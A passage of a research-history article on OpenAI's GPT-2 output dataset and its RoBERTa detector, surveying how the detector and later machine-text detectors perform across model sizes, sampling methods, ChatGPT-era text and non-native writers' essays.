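| XL, pure | 0.937 | 0.836 | 0.434 | 0.382 |
| Small, top-k | 0.247 | 0.328 | 0.975 | 0.924 |
| XL, top-k | 0.223 | 0.322 | 0.967 | 0.932 |

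Changing the model size made little difference. The detector trained on Small did as well on XL's pure samples as the one trained on XL. This supports staged release, because defenders can use text from a smaller model to prepare for a larger one. However, they may have to adjust the detector's threshold. The detector trained on XL's pure samples ranked Small's well, with an AUC of 0.937, but labelled only 74% of the texts correctly.

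The detectors did worse than guessing when the test samples were generated with a different sampling method from the training samples. The detector trained on XL's top-k samples had an AUC of 0.223 on Small's pure samples, meaning that in 78% of pairs of one human and one machine text, it rated the human text as more machine-like. The reason, probably the same as for OpenAI's detectors, is that top-k samples are more predictable than human text, while pure samples are less predictable.

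BERT had the same problem in Ippolito and colleagues' tests. Its accuracy on pure samples was 44% when it was trained on top-k samples, but after training on nucleus samples it was at least 78% accurate on all three kinds. Fröhling and Zubiaga trained a detector on all four GPT-2 sets together. Overall accuracy was 78.5%, but accuracy on XL's top-k samples fell from 85.8% to 68.2%.

The detectors trained on a single GPT-2 set all failed on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, scoring between 47 and 54%. The GPT-3 samples were also generated with a different sampling method (nucleus with p = 0.85), so the test doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the new model.

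### Attention maps and short texts

Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, looked for signs of machine writing in the way BERT processes a text. Each of BERT's many "attention heads" computes weights that determine how much information each token takes from every other token. The researchers treated these weights as a network, with tokens as points and a link wherever a weight exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, weak links disappear, loops break and the network falls into separate pieces. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the numbers of pieces and loops at each threshold (the "topological features"), along with other features such as how long each piece or loop lasts as the threshold rises.

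They tested the method on three sets of texts. The first paired WebText with pure samples from Small, the second paired real Amazon reviews with pure samples from the XL model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on reviews, and the third paired real news with articles generated by GROVER.

| Detector | WebText and Small | Amazon reviews and fine-tuned XL | News and GROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 68.1% | 54.2% | 56.9% |
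| Topological features | 86.9% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| All attention-map features | 87.7% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| BERT, fully trained | 88.7% | 60.1% | 62.9% |

The features performed nearly as well as a fully trained BERT, without any further training of BERT itself. One feature measures how much of the attention weight lies on the strongest links that connect all the tokens without forming a loop, and it alone gave 82% on the WebText set. BERT's attention concentrates on these links in human texts and spreads more evenly in GPT-2's texts.

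The TF-IDF score of 68.1% is about 20 points below the 88.29% that OpenAI reported for the same model and sampling method. Kushnareva and colleagues cut every text to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, although the originals averaged more than 500 tokens. They also trained on 20,000 texts per class instead of 250,000. OpenAI had found that accuracy was about 15% lower on texts of 500 characters, which is close to the 128-token limit. That alone would lower 88% to around 75%, so length probably explains most of the gap and the smaller training set much of the rest. Accuracies on this dataset are comparable only between studies that used similar text lengths and amounts of training data.

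The amount of training data probably also explains much of the poor result on Amazon reviews, for which Kushnareva and colleagues used only 5,000 training texts per class. Jawahar and colleagues had trained RoBERTa on the same collection of reviews and found that to reach 90% accuracy it needed 15,000 examples per class for top-k samples, 50,000 for nucleus samples and 200,000 for pure samples. They called this requirement impractical. OpenAI's files were large enough to meet it, but a platform could hardly collect 200,000 texts from an unknown spammer.

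They also read 100 machine-written reviews that RoBERTa had mistaken for human writing. They judged 73 fluent enough to fool people too, and 27 of those were very short, with a median of 24 words. Ten contained factual errors. One put Harrison Ford in a remake of *Dracula*, a mistake that a reader who knows films would catch but a detector that relies on patterns of wording would miss.

Kushnareva and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on text from Small work on pure samples from the larger models, Medium, Large and XL. Their detector, which uses topological features, lost less accuracy than the others, although fully trained BERT was slightly better on Small. They did not compare it with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, the strongest kind of detector at the time.

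### A standard test

By 2020 OpenAI's dataset was much larger than any other public collection for detection research. A survey by Jawahar and colleagues listed ten sets of texts, six of them from OpenAI's release. Each of the six had 250,000 machine-written training texts, while the largest of the other four had about 10,000.

The dataset was still the most common one for evaluating detectors when Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor revised their survey, *Machine Generated Text*, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They summarised 14 detection approaches. Researchers had tested 11 of them on GPT-2's text, though not always from this dataset, and only three on GPT-3's.

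By then the dataset no longer resembled the text people were generating. The survey notes that nucleus sampling had largely replaced top-k sampling, but half of the machine texts in the main files are top-k samples and the other half were drawn without truncation. The survey also criticises the usual practice of testing on equal numbers of human and machine texts, because machine text may be rare in real use.

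The files also contain no text altered to avoid detection. Jawahar and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Max Wolff, who replaced some letters with lookalike characters. The share of machine texts that a RoBERTa detector caught fell from 97.44% to 0.26%. Misspelling some words instead reduced it to 22.68%.

### Uses beyond detection

The dataset also helped researchers measure how good a model's writing is. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed a score for how closely a collection of machine texts resembles a collection of human ones. They prompted GPT-2 with the first 35 tokens of each of the 5,000 documents in OpenAI's WebText test file, and used the rest of each document as the human continuation.

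MAUVE takes account of two kinds of error: a model may write things that people wouldn't, or fail to write things that they would. Call the distribution of human text P and that of machine text Q. A standard measure of how badly one distribution covers another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P | Q) = sum over all texts x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

This divergence becomes infinite if people write even one text that the model cannot produce, which is nearly always the case with top-k or nucleus sampling. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compare P and Q with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ varies between 0 and 1, the divergences KL(Q | R) and KL(P | R) trace a curve. MAUVE is the area under a rescaled version of this curve, and a score of 1 means the distributions are identical.

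Nobody can list all possible texts, so the program uses GPT-2 Large to turn each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into 500 clusters, and compares how many human and machine texts fall into each. The resulting scores agreed closely with crowd workers' judgments of how human-like the texts were (a rank correlation of 0.95).

| GPT-2 size | MAUVE, pure sampling | MAUVE, nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
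| Small | 0.589 | 0.878 |
| Medium | 0.373 | 0.915 |
| Large | 0.845 | 0.936 |
| XL | 0.882 | 0.940 |

These scores help explain an odd result from OpenAI's TF-IDF baseline. It detected Medium's pure samples slightly more easily than Small's, while Large's were much harder to detect. MAUVE ranks the models in the same order on newly generated text, and the crowd workers also rated Medium's pure samples a little below Small's. The pattern therefore seems to come from the models rather than the detector or the released files. It disappears with nucleus sampling, so the cause is probably the unlikely tokens that pure sampling lets through. These tokens can produce many odd words. Kushnareva and colleagues counted 532,000 different words in Small's pure samples, compared with 220,000 in the same number of human texts.

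Pillutla and colleagues, like Ippolito and colleagues, needed only the files of human-written text. Researchers could generate their own GPT-2 outputs once the models were public, but OpenAI had not released the rest of WebText.

In its May 2019 update, OpenAI also said it was releasing the outputs to support research on bias, but how much they helped is unclear. Jawahar and colleagues cite OpenAI's own reports on GPT-2 and GPT-3, not outside analyses of the dataset, as evidence that language models reproduce gender, racial and religious bias. Studies of bias often give a model prompts that differ only in the group they mention and compare what it writes. Researchers couldn't do this with the released files, but after November 2019 they could run such tests directly on all four GPT-2 models.

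## The dataset and its detector after ChatGPT (late 2022 to 2026)

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many people wanted to know whether a given text came from it. Anyone could paste text into a free web page hosted by Hugging Face and get a score from the RoBERTa detector. But OpenAI had trained the detector on the output of GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model from three years earlier.

Users opened about 30 issues and pull requests in the dataset repository's first three and a half years, and some 20 more in roughly the next six months, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the list. One user asked for a detector that could spot ChatGPT's output. Another complained that the existing detector often labelled simplified English as AI output. Both issues were still open in August 2025. On Hugging Face, the user Dan-M asked in *Newer GPT version detection* whether anyone planned to train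 a new detector on later models.

Hugging Face staff wrote the model card for OpenAI's detector, which they describe as a tool for detecting GPT-2's text. They strongly advise against using it on suspected ChatGPT text to make "grave allegations of academic misconduct", because its results might be wrong.

### The detector on newer models' text

An early test of the detector on ChatGPT's writing looked encouraging. For *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (2023), Gao, Howard and colleagues took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write 50 more from those abstracts' titles. The detector separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.94. At the best cutoff, it caught 86% of ChatGPT's abstracts and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones. Four of the researchers, who judged the abstracts without knowing their source, caught 68% and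 wrongly flagged 14%.

However, Gao and colleagues chose the cutoff after seeing the scores, and they set it very low, flagging any abstract that the detector rated more than 1.46% "fake". About a quarter of ChatGPT's abstracts scored below 13%, so a user with a 50% cutoff would have missed at least that many.

The detector did worse on a wider range of texts. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from the output of 11 language models in eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes and poetry. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured how much of each model's text the detector caught.

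| Detector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa detector, smaller version | 84.0% | 74.7% | 65.4% | 42.4% |
| RoBERTa detector, larger version | 96.3% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| A RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's text | 36.7% | 54.2% | 66.1% | 30.0% |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 68.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 91.9% |

The larger version of OpenAI's detector did better than the smaller one on GPT-2's text but worse on text from eight of the ten newer models, which suggests that it had learned more patterns specific to GPT-2's text. The smaller version did worst on GPT-4's news articles. With ordinary sampling, it flagged 6.7% of them, barely more than the 5% of human texts it flagged.

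Old training data was not the only problem, since the detector trained on ChatGPT's text caught barely more of it than OpenAI's smaller detector did. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, caught nearly all of ChatGPT's text but did poorly on GPT-2's. A likely reason is that ChatGPT's text is unusually predictable. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Human texts had an average perplexity of 9.1 when scored by the model LLaMA 7B, compared with 8.3 for GPT-2's texts and 3.4 for ChatGPT's.

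### Non-native English writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese education forum and were written in 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as machine-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

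OpenAI's GPT-2 detector was one of the seven. Liang and colleagues give the address of its web page on Hugging Face. The code for that page includes the script for downloading the GPT-2 dataset. The 61% is an average across the seven detectors, not the rate for OpenAI's alone. But all seven flagged the same 18 essays, so OpenAI's wrongly flagged at least 18 of the 91, or about 20%.

Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues concluded that the detectors were penalising a limited vocabulary, and tested this by having ChatGPT change the wording. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. ChatGPT had edited both sets, so the detectors were evidently responding more to simple wording than to ChatGPT's involvement.

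The samples were small, and the two groups of essays differed in more than their writers' first language. Perplexity may also explain less about OpenAI's detector, which doesn't calculate it. That detector's training examples of human writing came from WebText, where essays by language learners were probably rare. Shen and colleagues found that such detectors often mislabel unfamiliar kinds of human writing.

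### OpenAI's 2023 classifier

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a new detector trained on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topic, with the machine texts written by models from several organisations. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the detector caught 26% of the machine texts in a "challenge set" and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, only about 3% of its flags would be correct in the earlier example of a million posts, 1% of them machine-written.

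OpenAI nevertheless called the classifier "significantly more reliable" than its previous one on text from recent systems. It told users not to rely on the result as their main evidence, and warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy, and said it was researching better "provenance techniques", ways to establish where a text came from.

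### GPT-Sentinel and later datasets

Researchers also began to build new datasets for ChatGPT, some modelled on the old one. For *GPT-Sentinel*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023) took 29,395 pages from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of WebText, and had gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, rephrase them paragraph by paragraph. The model used curly closing quotation marks and regular paragraph breaks, while the web pages did not, so the researchers standardised both to stop detectors from relying on them.

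They trained two detectors on the result, one based on RoBERTa and one on Google's language model T5. They also tested both on the GPT-2 dataset, using pure samples from XL, and compared them with OpenAI's 2023 classifier and their own reproduction of the RoBERTa detector.

| Detector | ChatGPT rephrasings caught | OpenWebText pages wrongly flagged | GPT-2 XL samples caught | WebText pages wrongly flagged |
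|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Sentinel | 98.7% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| RoBERTa-Sentinel | 96.8% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 17.2% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 20.2% | 4.9% | 56.0% | 13.6% |
| RoBERTa detector (reproduced) | 13.2% | 2.8% | 92.6% | 6.4% |

The detector trained on GPT-2's text missed 87% of ChatGPT's rephrasings, and the two trained on the rephrasings flagged human pages more often than they flagged GPT-2's samples. The earlier studies found a similar reversal between top-k and pure samples. The cause may be the same, since ChatGPT's text, like top-k samples, is unusually predictable.

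Chen and colleagues report two accuracies for the GPT-2 detector on ChatGPT's text, 38.5% and 54.98%. The lower figure comes from a test with more than twice as many machine texts as human ones. Weighting the two kinds equally gives an accuracy of about 55%, which is little better than guessing.

Its AUC was 0.61, far below the 0.94 in Gao and colleagues' test. AUC covers all cutoffs, so the choice of cutoff can't explain the difference. The task probably explains much of it. ChatGPT had to make up the medical abstracts from a title, but a rephrased page keeps the facts, names and order of the human original.

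*DeBERTa-Sentinel*, by Rehman and Islam (2026), extends this dataset. They kept the human pages and 9,374 of the GPT-3.5 rephrasings, and added 10,400 rephrasings by Meta's LLaMA and 8,283 by Anthropic's Claude. Their detector, based on Microsoft's DeBERTa model, reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for RoBERTa-Sentinel. When they trained it without Claude's text, it still detected all of Claude's rephrasings and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the human pages.

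Punctuation may partly explain that result. Rehman and Islam used the cleaned version of the human pages but left LLaMA's and Claude's output almost unchanged, so the quotation marks and line breaks that Chen and colleagues had standardised could again distinguish the machine texts from the human ones. The test is also weak evidence about current models, since Rehman and Islam deliberately left out even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were two years old by then.

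Other people reused the 2019 files directly. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AI Text Dectection Pile* lists 260,000 of the GPT-2 outputs and all 260,000 WebText documents, along with text from GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-J. The WebText documents make up about a quarter of the pile's human texts.

### Sampling methods revisited

The GPT-2 dataset included two sampling methods, but most later collections did not vary the method. None of the 12 earlier datasets that Dugan and colleagues compared with RAID did. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, studied the effect of sampling with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. They took 2,000 human texts from RAID and generated a counterpart to each under 37 sampling settings.

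The settings included pure, top-k and nucleus sampling, as well as temperatures above 1, which make unlikely tokens more common, and a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on each setting and tested it on all the others. The table gives average accuracies for groups of settings.

| Trained on | Pure | Top-k | Nucleus | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty |
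|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 96% | 92% | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| Top-k | 89% | 95% | 95% | 68% | 76% |
| Nucleus | 77% | 89% | 93% | 61% | 65% |
| All settings mixed | 95% | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The main finding from 2019 still holds. A detector trained on one model's text can fail on text from that same model if someone changes the sampling method. Training on a mixture of sampling methods largely solves this, with at least 95% accuracy on every setting.

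In OpenAI's tests, detectors trained on nucleus samples transferred best, and those trained on top-k samples failed on pure samples. This ranking did not hold in Dubois and colleagues' tests with Llama, where detectors trained on top-k samples did better on pure samples than those trained on nucleus samples. The settings differed, though: OpenAI's nucleus samples used a p of 0.8 to 1.0, while Dubois and colleagues went as low as 0.3, which removes far more of the distribution. They also used values of k up to 1,000, which removes much less of it than OpenAI's 40.

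The earlier pattern in probabilities also reappeared. Human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3, and pure samples were less predictable, at 38.1. Nucleus samples were more predictable than human text at p = 0.9 (10.4) and less predictable at p = 0.95 (19.1). Zellers and colleagues had found GROVER's articles hardest to detect in almost the same range of p.

This pattern still causes trouble for zero-shot detectors. Binoculars measures how unlikely a text is under one model, then divides that by how unlikely a second model's predictions are under the first model at the same points. The division is meant to correct for passages where any next word would be hard to predict. A low score indicates machine writing. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.97 on nucleus samples with p = 0.9, but only 0.02 at a temperature of 1.1 and 0.07 with a mild repetition penalty of 1.05. In the last two cases, it separated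 the texts almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for suspiciously high scores, could fix this. Many of the texts at the extreme settings were also nonsense that a human reader would notice.

A change in the human texts was harder to handle. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC news articles in the test with news from another source, the average accuracy of RoBERTa detectors trained on mixed settings fell to 72%.

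Researchers also still use OpenAI's simplest zero-shot method as a baseline. It scores a text by its probability. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026; first posted October 2025) credits the method to Solaiman and colleagues' 2019 report. With GPT-2 Large computing the probabilities, the method had an AUC of 0.85 on text from GPT-2 XL and 0.50, the same as guessing, on text from GPT-5-Chat.

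Their own detector, SurpMark, uses the same probabilities to sort tokens into six or seven levels of surprise. It counts how often a text moves from one level to another and compares these counts with those of known human and machine texts. Language models tend to follow a surprising token with a very predictable one, a pattern that a total over the whole text does not capture. SurpMark's AUC on GPT-5-Chat was 0.81 with seven levels. Clark and colleagues had suggested similar binning in 2019.

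### The repository since 2023

The dataset should still be available from Microsoft's Azure, at the address in OpenAI's README. The last recorded change to the repository was on 13 December 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. That change may have been an update to the download script, since a user proposed one at about that time. SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, lists the repository as inactive. Users have continued to ask questions there. One from 2025, about the training method, had no replies by August.

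OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable set of outputs for any later model. In 2020 it released a much smaller file of GPT-3 samples, which Fröhling and Zubiaga used in their tests. In 2023 Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic public dataset of ChatGPT's output, so they generated their own through OpenAI's paid interface. Dugan and colleagues compared 12 collections in 2024, none of which came from OpenAI.
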